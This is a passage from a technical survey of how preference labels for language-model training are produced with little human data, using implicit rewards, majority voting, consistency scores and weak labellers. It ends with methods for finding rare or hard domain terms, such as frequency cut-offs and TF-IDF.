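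Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, measured this length bias directly. Their method, DICE, starts with a model that has already had DPO on a full preference dataset, samples 16 answers per prompt, and pairs the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE therefore subtracts a length penalty:

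score(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − α · (length of y in characters)

A random search finds the penalty weight α that brings the average length gap closest to zero. With α = 0.023, the gap fell to 21 characters. Zephyr 7B's length-corrected win rate started at 12.7%. One round with the penalty raised it to 18.9%, but one round without it raised it only to 13.3%. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%.

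DICE also mixes some of the original preference pairs into each round so that the model does not forget what it learned from them. After two rounds, Zephyr reached a length-corrected win rate of 20.7%, and a Llama 3 8B model rose from 18.2% to 27.6%. When a prompted judge labelled the pairs instead, the two models reached 14.1% and 21.8%. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* also compares the implicit reward's labels with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for one trained on about nine times as much. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the implicit reward's lead over the model trained on more data is uncertain.

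DICE takes its denominator from the model before the latest round of training, whereas Kim and colleagues always used the original model. They tested both choices in their second round. The length-corrected win rate was 15.1% with the original model, 13.7% with the previous round's model, and 12.8% with no reference model, when the policy's raw probability decided the label.

The margin between two implicit rewards can also serve as a filter. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal et al., 2025) drops pairs with small margins from an existing dataset and adds pairs of the policy's own answers with large margins. The reasoning is that a small margin often indicates an ambiguous pair, from which a model tends to learn irrelevant features such as length. On a 1.1B model, filtering by margin produced rewards that followed GPT-4's scores closely and answer length only weakly, while filtering by GPT-4's own scores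 did not remove the length bias. But a large margin only means that the policy agrees strongly with the label, so the filter keeps pairs where the policy and the label share a mistake.

### Majority voting

For questions with a definite answer, a pipeline can do without scores altogether. It samples many solutions, extracts the final answer from each, and uses the most frequent one as a pseudo-label. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, turned it into a reward:

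r(y) = 1 if the final answer of y matches the majority answer, and 0 otherwise

They sampled 64 solutions per question, took a vote on the answer, and trained on 32 of the solutions with reinforcement learning. The training questions were the benchmark questions without their answers. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the untrained model as the baseline.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
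|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

The model became more accurate than the majority vote of its original version. This is possible because the vote is repeated throughout training, so the labels improve as the model does. The gains varied widely between models. On average across the four benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.2 points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 23.8.

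The votes can also produce preference pairs, in which the chosen solution reaches the majority answer and the rejected one reaches a different answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this version with DPO in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They also cite earlier reports that models can improve even with spurious rewards, so higher accuracy after training doesn't prove that the votes were right.

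Whether a vote helps depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Take a question with two possible answers and five independent votes, each correct with probability 0.6. The majority is correct if three, four or five votes are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If each vote has a 40% chance of being correct, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. More votes make both effects stronger.

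| Number of votes | Majority correct, at 60% each | Majority correct, at 40% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% |

Wang and colleagues separate two kinds of error behind these figures. The first occurs when, by chance, the majority among m samples is not the answer the model gives most often. If a single sample is correct with probability ρ, the chance of this is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), which falls exponentially as m grows. The second occurs when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. More samples cannot fix this, and nobody can detect it from the votes without outside information, because the model can agree with itself just as strongly on a wrong answer as on a right one.

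With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. If 30% of the samples are correct and no single wrong answer exceeds 10%, a vote over many samples will nearly always pick the correct answer. Voting therefore suits maths problems, where careless slips lead to many different wrong answers. A multiple-choice test such as GPQA has only a few wrong options, so the wrong votes are less spread out, which may be one reason voting helped less there.

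### Why the votes are not independent

The calculation assumes the votes are independent and each has the same 60% chance of being right. Separately sampled answers from one model to one question meet this condition. But 60% is usually an average over many questions, and the samples for any one question share the same weights, training data and prompt wording. If the model has learned a false fact, it will tend to repeat it in every sample.

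Suppose a model gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, and is right on 60% of questions. Its five votes are always unanimous, so voting leaves its accuracy at 60%. Now suppose it has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, which also averages 60%. A five-way vote raises accuracy to 99% on the easy half but lowers it to 16% on the hard half, so overall accuracy falls to 58%. Voting here improves labels that were already mostly correct and worsens the ones that most needed improvement.

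Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers from a 1.5B Qwen model for each of 83 competition problems. Nearly all the answers agreed on some problems, while on others they were widely scattered.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods meant to make the votes less alike. One also collects votes on a rephrased version of the question, and the other combines votes from several models. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depended on the wording, and a second model may not have learned the same falsehoods as the first, though models with similar training data will share many of them.

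Other methods adjust how much each vote counts. Wang and colleagues weight the pairs for each prompt in proportion to ν^(1/T), where ν is the probability that the current policy assigns to the label. When the vote is split, they lower T, which shifts weight to pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled and so makes the update more cautious. Across five models and six benchmarks, this matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 cases. The method corrects only for chance in sampling, so a unanimous wrong vote still affects training in full. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a majority answer as correct only under strict conditions and using negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.

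A vote also works poorly when several answers are right. Two correct translations of a technical term would split the votes, and the less common one would count as wrong. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses this problem and notes that most existing methods still rely on how often the model produces an answer.

### Agreement on single facts

Two long answers almost never match word for word, so a pipeline can't count votes on them as it would on numbers. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, count agreement on individual statements instead. The method, ACPO, works in five steps:

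1. The model writes 30 answers to a question.
2. A program splits each answer into sentences and treats every sentence as one fact.
3. A small separate network converts the sentences into vectors, and a clustering program groups sentences with similar meanings.
4. Each sentence earns its answer +1 if its cluster has at least two members, and −1 if it stands alone.
5. The answer with the highest total becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest total the rejected one.

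An answer with five shared sentences and one isolated sentence scores 5 − 1 = 4. This scoring assumes that a model tends to repeat what it knows and to invent different details each time when it doesn't know. Without the penalty for isolated sentences, the policy wrote longer answers with more errors. But a correct detail also loses a point if only one of the 30 answers mentions it, and a false statement gains a point if it appears twice. A rare fact about a specialist term could easily be penalised this way.

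Chen and colleagues trained two models on 2,097 questions and compared ACPO with FactAlign, which checks each claim against Wikipedia. The figures are the percentages of correct claims on two tests.

| Model and test | Before | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general questions | 79.8% | 83.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 55.9% | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini, general questions | 78.0% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
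| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7% | 47.1% | 51.8% |

ACPO did better in three of the four cases, without using any outside source of facts. Part of Phi-3's improvement came from making fewer claims, an average of 67 per biography instead of 88. Llama 3 became more accurate while making more claims. A second round of ACPO raised Phi-3's agreement score but lowered its accuracy on biographies from 51.8% to 48.2%, so a model can become more consistent but less accurate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

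They chose agreement over self-evaluation partly because an earlier study had found it a better guide to factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' results favoured self-evaluation, but their method had the benefit of 82,000 prompts with known answers. Many specialist fields have no such answers, so self-evaluation would lack that advantage there.

### Cost, tasks and assumptions

A language model can read a finished answer much faster than it can write one, because it processes all the existing tokens at once but must generate new tokens one at a time. This difference largely determines how long each method takes.

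| Source of the label | Work for each prompt | Suitable tasks | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" or "true" | One reading of each answer or claim | Tasks with a clear yes-or-no question | The model can recognise a good answer without written reasoning |
| Implicit reward | Two readings of each answer, one by each model | Open-ended answers, including matters of taste | Earlier preference training carries over to new prompts |
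| Majority vote | Dozens of sampled solutions | Maths and other tasks with short, checkable answers | The most frequent answer is correct |
| Agreement on facts | Dozens of long answers, plus clustering | Long factual answers | Repeated statements are true and isolated ones false |

Yuan and colleagues' loop grades four answers three times each, so the model writes 12 justifications of up to 100 words each. Labelling the same answers by the probability of "yes" takes only four tokens. Voting needs no grading, but generating 64 solutions takes 16 times as much compute as generating four of the same length. ACPO took 3.3 seconds per question to label answers, excluding the time to generate them, compared with 922 seconds or more when GPT-4 checked the facts.

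The option needing the least compute would be to reward confidence directly, for example with the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which requires no reference model or second sample. He and colleagues compared several such rewards with majority voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using 17,000 maths problems. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made the model's answers too short, and rewarding low uncertainty per token made it repeat itself. Majority voting kept working for longer, as did a reward for how far each token's probabilities were from uniform. He and colleagues also show that all these rewards make the model more confident in answers it was already more likely to give, an effect called sharpening.

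The implicit reward carries preferences from earlier labels, so unlike a count of matching answers, it can reflect what a labeller wanted in tone, detail or helpfulness. But those labels may have covered only general conversation, and training on them would not necessarily teach a policy to rank two explanations of a rare legal or medical term correctly.

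## How good are model labels, and how much human data is still needed?

Whether a model's labels can replace human ones depends first on how often the two agree. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people about which chatbot answer was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Recent studies of particular tasks report both higher and lower rates.

Models and people agree often when the labeller applies a clear rule. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model and six people judged whether answers broke specific rules. The model agreed with individual annotators in 86.7% of cases, and the annotators agreed with each other in 88.9%. But these were yes-or-no decisions about single answers, not choices between two. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) tested preference labels on 400 pairs of caregivers' replies in dementia-care conversations. Three people judged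 each pair, and labels based on a model's quality scores matched their majority verdict 81.3% of the time.

People often disagree on matters of taste, which makes a model's agreement with them harder to interpret. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, while a model agreed with the majority 72% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's vote. If each person sides with the majority two-thirds of the time, two people will agree on (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of pairs, even though each matches the majority only about five points less often than the model. A fairer test in the same study left out one annotator at a time, then compared that annotator's labels and the model's with those of the remaining annotators. The model did at least as well as the omitted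 annotator in 84.1% of comparisons.

Pipelines can also keep only the labels on which several models agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three model verdicts to label pairs of grammar corrections and discarded pairs on which the verdicts were split. Among pairs where human annotators reached a consensus, the model labels matched it 77.4% of the time when the model verdicts were unanimous and 57.9% of the time when they were split. Each group had at most 50 pairs, so the gap could be due to chance.

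Adding more models to a vote helps little if they make the same mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight models compare chatbot answers that contained advertising. A majority vote of all eight was less accurate than a single smaller 8B model trained with DPO on human preferences, which had learned something from the human labels that the vote did not supply.

### The 2023 comparison of AI and human feedback

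Agreement with human labels is an indirect test of model labels, since the labels are meant to produce a good policy. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared policies trained on model labels with policies trained on human labels for summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. People preferred the two at similar rates. This is stronger evidence than most later studies offer, because people made the final comparison.

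Training worked even when the labeller was the same size as the policy, and even when it was the exact checkpoint from which the policy started. According to Google DeepMind's slides on the same study, taking scores directly from the labeller worked slightly better than using the usual separate reward model. On the helpfulness task, the resulting policy beat the starting model 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the usual method. Larger labellers matched human preferences more often, and prompting the labeller to reason before answering consistently helped.

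The models are now old, and the tasks required little specialist knowledge. The result shows that model labels can be good enough for everyday summaries and conversation, but not that they are good enough for medicine or law.

### How few labels can training start from?

Later studies keep a small set of seed labels and let the policy label the rest. Kim and colleagues' implicit-reward method normally starts from 2,000 labels, but they also tested seed sets of other sizes. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral 7B, before and after two rounds of self-labelling.

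| Share of UltraFeedback's labels | Approximate number of pairs | Seed labels only | After self-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 500 | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| 1.7% | 1,000 | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 3.3% | 2,000 | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 11.4% | 18.5% |

A model trained on about 1,000 seed labels with self-labelling did better than one trained on 6,000 without it. With self-labelling, each larger seed set still gave a better final model. Results also depended on which pairs were chosen, as three different samples of 2,000 pairs led to win rates of 16.2%, 13.8% and 16.4%.

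Kim and colleagues also tried the method with no seed labels. They used an instruction-trained Mistral model as the policy and its base version as the reference model, so the implicit reward reflected what the model had learned from instruction training. The length-corrected win rate rose only from 10.1% to 11.6%.

Zephyr 7B, which starts from the same base model and trained on all of UltraFeedback, scored 11.8%. But it trained on answers from other models, whereas Kim and colleagues' policy kept learning from its own new answers. Some of the policy's advantage may come from those on-policy answers, so these results don't mean that 2,000 labels contain as much information as 60,000.

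Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*, used the same number of seed labels but trained the policy to withstand mistakes in its own. In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other responds. Here the policy moves first, and an imaginary adversary then changes the preference data to make the policy look as bad as possible:

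max over π of ( min over P of E[ log σ(margin) ] ), where W(P, P₀) ≤ ε

P₀ is the distribution of margins in the recorded data, P is the adversary's altered version, and E is the expectation over P. The Wasserstein distance W is the average distance the margins must move to turn one distribution into the other. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.01, the adversary can move the margins by a total of 1. It could use all of this on one pair, changing its margin from 0.5 to −0.5 as though the label were wrong, and leave the other 99 alone. In practice, the method uses the adversary's solution to give some pairs more weight in training.

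Chu and colleagues prove that if the true preferences lie within ε of the recorded ones, the policy falls short of the best possible result by an amount at most proportional to ε. Their working version only approximates this guarantee, because it replaces the loss curve with a few straight lines and solves the problem in separate groups of pairs. The guarantee also covers only small errors, so a labeller that consistently misjudges a whole subject could easily fall outside it.

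The table compares results after three rounds, all starting from 2,000 labels. Each cell gives the length-corrected win rate followed by the raw one.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Seed labels only | 9.0% / 7.7% | 20.6% / 18.0% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 15.4% / 21.1% | 21.9% / 25.0% |
| Chu and colleagues' method | 24.4% / 35.8% | 33.3% / 40.1% |

The improvement is large, but there are reasons to be cautious about the headline figures. Kim and colleagues reported better results for their own method on Llama, 25.0% and 34.8%, so the lead on that model may be smaller. On MT-Bench, the Mistral model scored 6.68, below the 6.81 it reached with the seed labels alone. The adversary accounts for less than a third of Mistral's improvement over the seed labels, because the same system with ε set to zero reached a length-corrected win rate of 19.8%.

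Length affected the raw win rate as well. Across three different seed samples, the rate rose from 24.5% to 29.1% to 32.9% as the average answer grew from 2,121 to 2,648 to 3,416 characters. The length-corrected rate stayed between 22.4% and 23.8%. In a separate test of group sizes, the default groups of 100 pairs gave a win rate of only 13.7%, perhaps because that test ran for fewer rounds. Groups of 300 raised this to 17.0% but took 14 times as long to compute.

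### Labels for answers that have no partner

Many specialist fields already have collections of questions with one good answer each, but a single answer can't form a preference pair. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, found a way to use them. Their method first trains on a small set of labelled pairs and scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. It then finds a threshold δ that best separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, by minimising

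P(chosen) · P(score < δ | chosen) + P(rejected) · P(score > δ | rejected)

This is the probability of putting an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, suppose scores centre on −0.8 for chosen answers and −1.4 for rejected answers, with equal spreads and equal numbers of each. The best threshold is then −1.1. An unpaired answer scoring −0.9 receives the pseudo-label "winning", and one scoring −1.3 receives "losing".

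Training gives the labelled pairs most of the weight at first, then gradually shifts it to the pseudo-labels. With 611 labelled pairs and 20,785 unpaired answers, the weight on the labelled pairs can fall to 2.9%. Mistral 7B reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% in this setting, while the best competing method reached 19.1% with ten times as many labelled pairs.

Llama 3 8B gained less. Its win rate was 15.0% with 611 labelled pairs, compared with 16.7% for KTO with 6,113. KTO is a method that learns from individual answers marked good or bad. This result contradicts the paper's claim that this model consistently beats strong baselines with a tenth of their labels.

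Lee and colleagues also trained models for medicine and business. A medical Llama model's win rate rose from 5.1% with 1,093 labelled pairs to 17.7% with 10,935, which suggests that extra labels still helped. But the benchmarks used, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, test general conversation, so the results don't show whether the model's medical answers improved.

Some of the benefit may come from imitation rather than better preference labels. In one example, the policy explained how to sew on a button in the same step-by-step form as an unpaired answer in its training data. If the unpaired answers are mostly good, raising their probability can help even when the threshold separates good answers from bad ones poorly.

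All these general-purpose experiments started from GPT-4's labels rather than human ones. They show that a policy can learn well from a few hundred or a few thousand trusted labels. The number of human labels needed for the same effect is less certain, because human labels are noisier.

### When the labeller is weaker than the policy

A small model can also learn from human labels and then label data for a larger one. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used labellers with 125 million and 500 million parameters to train policies with up to 14 billion. Each labeller learned from the labels on 30% of a dataset and then labelled the other 70%. The datasets were Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries in TL;DR, which both contain human preferences, and UltraFeedback.

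The labeller gives each answer a score s, and the answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one. The pair's weight in the DPO loss depends on the gap between the scores:

weight = 2 · ( σ(s⁺ − s⁻) − 0.5 )

A pair with equal scores gets a weight of zero. A score gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 2 gives 0.76. The policy therefore learns mostly from pairs on which the labeller is confident.

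The labellers agreed with the human labels in HH-RLHF only 63–69% of the time, but policies trained on their weighted labels often did better than policies trained on the human labels. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 policies trained on the same 70% of the pairs. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which a reward model scored the policy's answer higher than the answer from the model before preference training.

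| Policy size | HH-RLHF, human labels | HH-RLHF, weak labeller | TL;DR, human labels | TL;DR, weak labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 53.4% | 63.3% | 51.8% | 60.3% |
| 3B | 66.0% | 73.3% | 55.0% | 62.7% |
| 7B | 71.1% | 75.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| 14B | 78.8% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 66.0% |

Afzali and colleagues also compared their method with training on every human label in the dataset. Using 30% of those labels, their method scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, by between 1 and 12.3 points. It scored two points lower in the eighth, on the full HH-RLHF dataset with a 1.3B policy.

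A weak labeller can help because the policy can already write both answers and the label only has to show which one to favour. The policy doesn't need to learn facts or writing skills from the labeller. At the start of DPO, a wrong label pushes the policy as hard as a right one, but in the opposite direction. If 65% of the labels are right and the mistakes are random, the average push is still in the right direction, but only 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 times as strong as with perfect labels. Over many pairs, the random mistakes tend to cancel out.

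Labelling errors don't cancel out if they are concentrated in one subject. Suppose a labeller is right on 80% of everyday pairs but only 40% of pairs about specialist terms, which make up a tenth of the data. Its overall accuracy is still 76%, but on the specialist pairs the average push towards the better answer is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so training makes those answers worse. Confidence weighting won't fix this if the labeller is confident in its mistakes, and more pairs of the same kind would reinforce the error.

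The advantage over human labels also shrinks as Qwen policies grow, from 9.9 points at 1.5B to 1.8 at 14B on HH-RLHF. The OPT models in the same study show no such steady decline. Each result comes from one training run, and a reward model, not a person, judged the answers. Before preference training, each policy learned to imitate the answers its labeller had chosen, so the human-labelled and weakly labelled policies may have had different starting points. This makes the comparison with human labels less reliable, because a weaker starting point is easier to beat.

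### What human annotation still adds

The best evidence for continued human labelling comes from tests in which no model assigns the final score. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's human-labelled dataset, and on three older datasets, starting from the same 70B Llama model each time. JudgeBench tests whether a reward model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and RM-Bench adds misleading differences in length and formatting.

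| Training data | Labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | Human | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English parts | Human | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all parts | Human | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Human | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | Human and model | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | Human and model | 73.6% | 64.9% |

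The datasets labelled only by people did best. But their prompts and answers also differ from those in the other datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who labelled them. The complete HelpSteer3 dataset led the best mixed dataset by only about two points on each test. The larger leads came from training on selected parts of HelpSteer3.

Human labels have their own biases. The reward model trained on the English parts preferred the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Two vendors supplied the annotators for these parts, and one vendor's annotators gave strong verdicts more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor's training may partly explain this.

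People also reward qualities that correctness tests don't measure. The annotators who compared code considered comments and style as well as whether the program worked. A reward model trained on their labels alone scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where guessing would give 50%. These labels may still be useful to a developer who wants readable code, though tests could replace them if the code only has to work.

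Released models have used both human and model-generated preference labels. GPT-4 produced all the preference labels used to train Zephyr 7B. Wang and colleagues describe RLHF as an important part of training the open models from DeepSeek, Meta's Llama family and Qwen. They add that even researchers working on automatically checkable rewards for maths and code stress the need for human feedback on other tasks. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), many systems that use AI feedback still keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

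Developers who can afford only some human labels need to decide which pairs people should judge. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a limited budget of human labels for selected comparisons and a model's probabilities for the rest, and trains with DPO on both. The method is meant to represent groups of people with different preferences. An earlier method, HyPER, predicts which mixture of human and model labels will produce the best reward model, but the HyPER paper doesn't test whether the same mixture also works for DPO.

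### How far to trust a model's verdict

Most of the studies that keep a small set of labels rely on win rates judged by another model. These are useful for comparing two versions of a policy when the same model judges both, the difference is large and the score corrects for length. Small differences mean little, because sampling alone can move a 20% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts by almost three points in either direction, and a different seed set can move it about as much.

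The judge may also share preferences with the labeller. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. In the UltraFeedback experiments, GPT-4 both labelled and judged, which can produce preference leakage, where a judge favours models trained on related labels. Benchmarks for reward models can have the same problem. GPT-4 decided the correct label for some of the harder chat questions in RewardBench, so reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences have an advantage.

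Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, show that a high win rate can be an incomplete measure of a model's performance. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. GPT-5-nano compared its summaries with human-written ones. After ordinary DPO on Reddit data, the model won 58.1% of the comparisons. They then made pseudo-labels for the news articles by marking a 70B model's summary as chosen and the existing human summary as rejected, without comparing their quality. DPO on these pairs raised the win rate to 78.5%.

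However, training the model to imitate the 70B model's summaries gave 83.4%, so the preference step did not produce the gain. Training on the pseudo-labels also made the summaries much more alike. It scored 0.06–0.07 on a measure of how much 16 summaries of one article differ in meaning, compared with 0.23 for DPO on Reddit data. Win rates don't measure this loss of variety because each answer is judged separately.

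People can check a model judge by voting on a sample of the pairs it labels. *DSArena* (2026) does this with 500 pairs of data analyses. It compares the choices of users and three model judges, looks for features that users and judges favour to different degrees, and checks whether their votes rank the competing models in the same order. The ranking check matters because a judge can disagree with people on many pairs and still rank the models correctly, if its mistakes don't consistently favour one model.

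Specialist subjects need particular care because a judge can reward an answer for sounding competent. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on engineering questions and tested them on cooking ones. The models often explained cooking as an engineering problem about heat and fat, and the judge frequently rated these answers helpful even when they did not suit a cook.

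## How are hard or rare domain terms found for labelling?

A team that can afford only a few thousand trusted labels has to choose what to label. In specialist fields, much of the difficulty lies in the vocabulary. Most methods for finding difficult terms come from machine translation and speech recognition, where one wrong term can make an otherwise accurate sentence useless. These methods look for terms that are rare, hard, or both.

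A program can find rare terms by counting how often each term occurs in a chosen body of text, without running any model. A term is hard if a particular model gets it wrong without help. The next version of that model may get it right, even though the term is as rare as before.

Hard and rare terms overlap because models tend to make more mistakes on words that seldom occur in their training data, but there are many exceptions. A translation system can easily mistranslate "pull request", the programming term for a proposed change to shared code, but counting single words would never pick it out because both words are common. In *Rare Word Recognition and Translation without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector in Speech*, Jing, Gong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o propose ten "rare" names and checked that Whisper-medium, a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser, got them all wrong. The ten include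 well-known names such as "Berlin Wall", "Goethe" and "Voltaire".

Average scores can hide how badly a model handles rare words. In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) tested a larger version of Whisper on English YouTube videos. Its word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript) was 5.8% overall, but 48% for rare words and about 5% for all the others. These figures imply that rare words made up only about 2% of the speech, too little to affect the average much.

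### Selecting terms by frequency

The simplest rule ranks words by how often they occur and keeps everything below a cut-off. In *Contextualized Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Le, Jain and colleagues (2021) applied this rule to LibriSpeech, a collection of 960 hours of recorded audiobooks. They treated the 5,000 most common words in the training transcripts, which account for 90% of all word occurrences, as common and the remaining 209,200 as rare. They used the rare words to test contextual biasing, in which a speech recogniser receives a list of words to favour. The list for each recording contained the rare words the speaker used and between 100 and 2,000 other rare words drawn at random.

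Later speech studies often reuse this list, even for recordings very different from audiobooks. He and Toda (2025) found in *PMF-CEC* that the list covers about 10% of the words in LibriSpeech's own test recordings but 27% of those in ATIS, a set of flight-booking requests. Words that are rare in novels can be routine when people book flights. The results of a frequency rule therefore depend heavily on the text used to count words, which should ideally resemble what the model learned from.

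The cut-off for rare words is a convention. For a voice assistant's recordings, *Robust Acoustic and Semantic Contextual Biasing in Neural Transducers for Speech Recognition* (2023) counts words outside the 1,000 most frequent as rare, and tests words that never occur in the training data separately. For YouTube videos, Huber and Waibel kept words that occurred at least four times but in only one video. The minimum count removes many one-off transcription errors, which would otherwise look like very rare words.

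Another approach limits how frequently a term can occur, instead of using its frequency rank. Yamashita, Nemoto and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Contextual ASR via SpeechLLM-based Error-Aware Selective Retrieval*, started with the words in a specialist dataset and kept those that occur at most once per million words in three general speech collections. They also removed number words, words shorter than three letters and anything containing a character other than a letter. These exclusions reduce noise but can remove real terms such as "B12".

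*Synthetic Data Domain Adaptation for ASR via LLM-based Text and Phonetic Respelling* (Yamashita, Nagatsuka and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead author, used a stricter rule. It kept only words that never occur in the three general collections and occur at least twice in the specialist test data. Both studies used random samples of 7,906 recordings from the same medical dataset. The once-per-million rule gave 7,198 terms, about twelve times as many as the 605 from the stricter rule.

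Frequency alone doesn't show whether a word matters to the field, since a rare word may be a misspelling or the name of a character in a novel. Some teams therefore start with a source about the subject. For a university course, He and Toda extracted the words from the lecture slides and kept those that were on the LibriSpeech rare list or occurred fewer than 15 times in the course's training transcripts. Le and colleagues took words from the titles and descriptions of videos, an average of 11 per video. Companies often have suitable lists of product or customer names too.

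### Comparing documents with TF-IDF

A count over a whole collection treats a word the same wherever it occurs. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, looks for words that are frequent in one document but occur in few others. In its standard form, the score of a term t in document d is

TF-IDF(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln( N / df(t) )

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the term occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(t) is the number that contain the term. If every document contains the term, the logarithm is zero and so is the score.

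A mixed collection of 1,000 contracts might include a shipping contract that contains the words "demurrage", a charge for keeping a ship in port too long, and "Halvorsen", the name of one of the parties.

| Word | Occurrences in this contract | Contracts containing it | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | 40 | 1,000 | 40 × ln 1 = 0 |
| vessel | 12 | 200 | 12 × ln 5 = 19.3 |
| demurrage | 5 | 10 | 5 × ln 100 = 23.0 |
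| Halvorsen | 6 | 1 | 6 × ln 1,000 = 41.4 |

Raw counts rank "shall" first and "demurrage" last, while TF-IDF ranks "demurrage" above both "vessel" and "shall". But the surname scores highest, so a pipeline meant to find only technical vocabulary needs another step to remove names. TF-IDF scores also depend on the rest of the collection. If all 1,000 contracts were about shipping and 900 mentioned demurrage, the term's score would fall to 5 × ln(1,000/900), or about 0.5.

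Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, compared raw counts with TF-IDF on research papers. Their program extracts up to about 300 key phrases from the abstracts in a field, then gathers sentences related to each phrase and treats each group of sentences as one document. When it ranks words by raw count, it drops those that occur in more than 80% of the groups, such as "learning" in artificial intelligence. With TF-IDF, the cutoff is 50%. For the phrase "machine learning", raw counts produced words such as "regression", "supervised" and "forest", while TF-IDF produced more specialised words such as "XGBoost", "AutoML" and "perceptron".

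TF-IDF finds terms that are distinctive of a subject, but these terms may be easy for a model. "XGBoost", for instance, is a popular machine-learning program that many web pages discuss.

### Selecting terms by error

A pipeline has to run the model to find hard terms. Each candidate term needs a correct version, such as a transcript, a human translation or a glossary entry. The pipeline gives the model the task without a glossary or word list, compares the output with the correct version, and treats the terms the model gets wrong as hard. This takes one model run per candidate.

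This test gives a yes-or-no result, but hardness can also be measured by degree. Sharma and colleagues stop a sentence just before a specialist term and check how high the model ranks the term's first token among possible next tokens. A rank of 1 means the token is the model's most likely continuation. If the term has several tokens, they rank each one given the correct earlier tokens, then average the ranks. They prefer ranks to probabilities because a model's probabilities are often poorly calibrated, especially after instruction training.

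They used these ranks to compare models, but a team could also use them to sort terms from easy to hard. The team would need several sentences for each term, because a poor rank in one sentence may only mean that another word fits equally well there.

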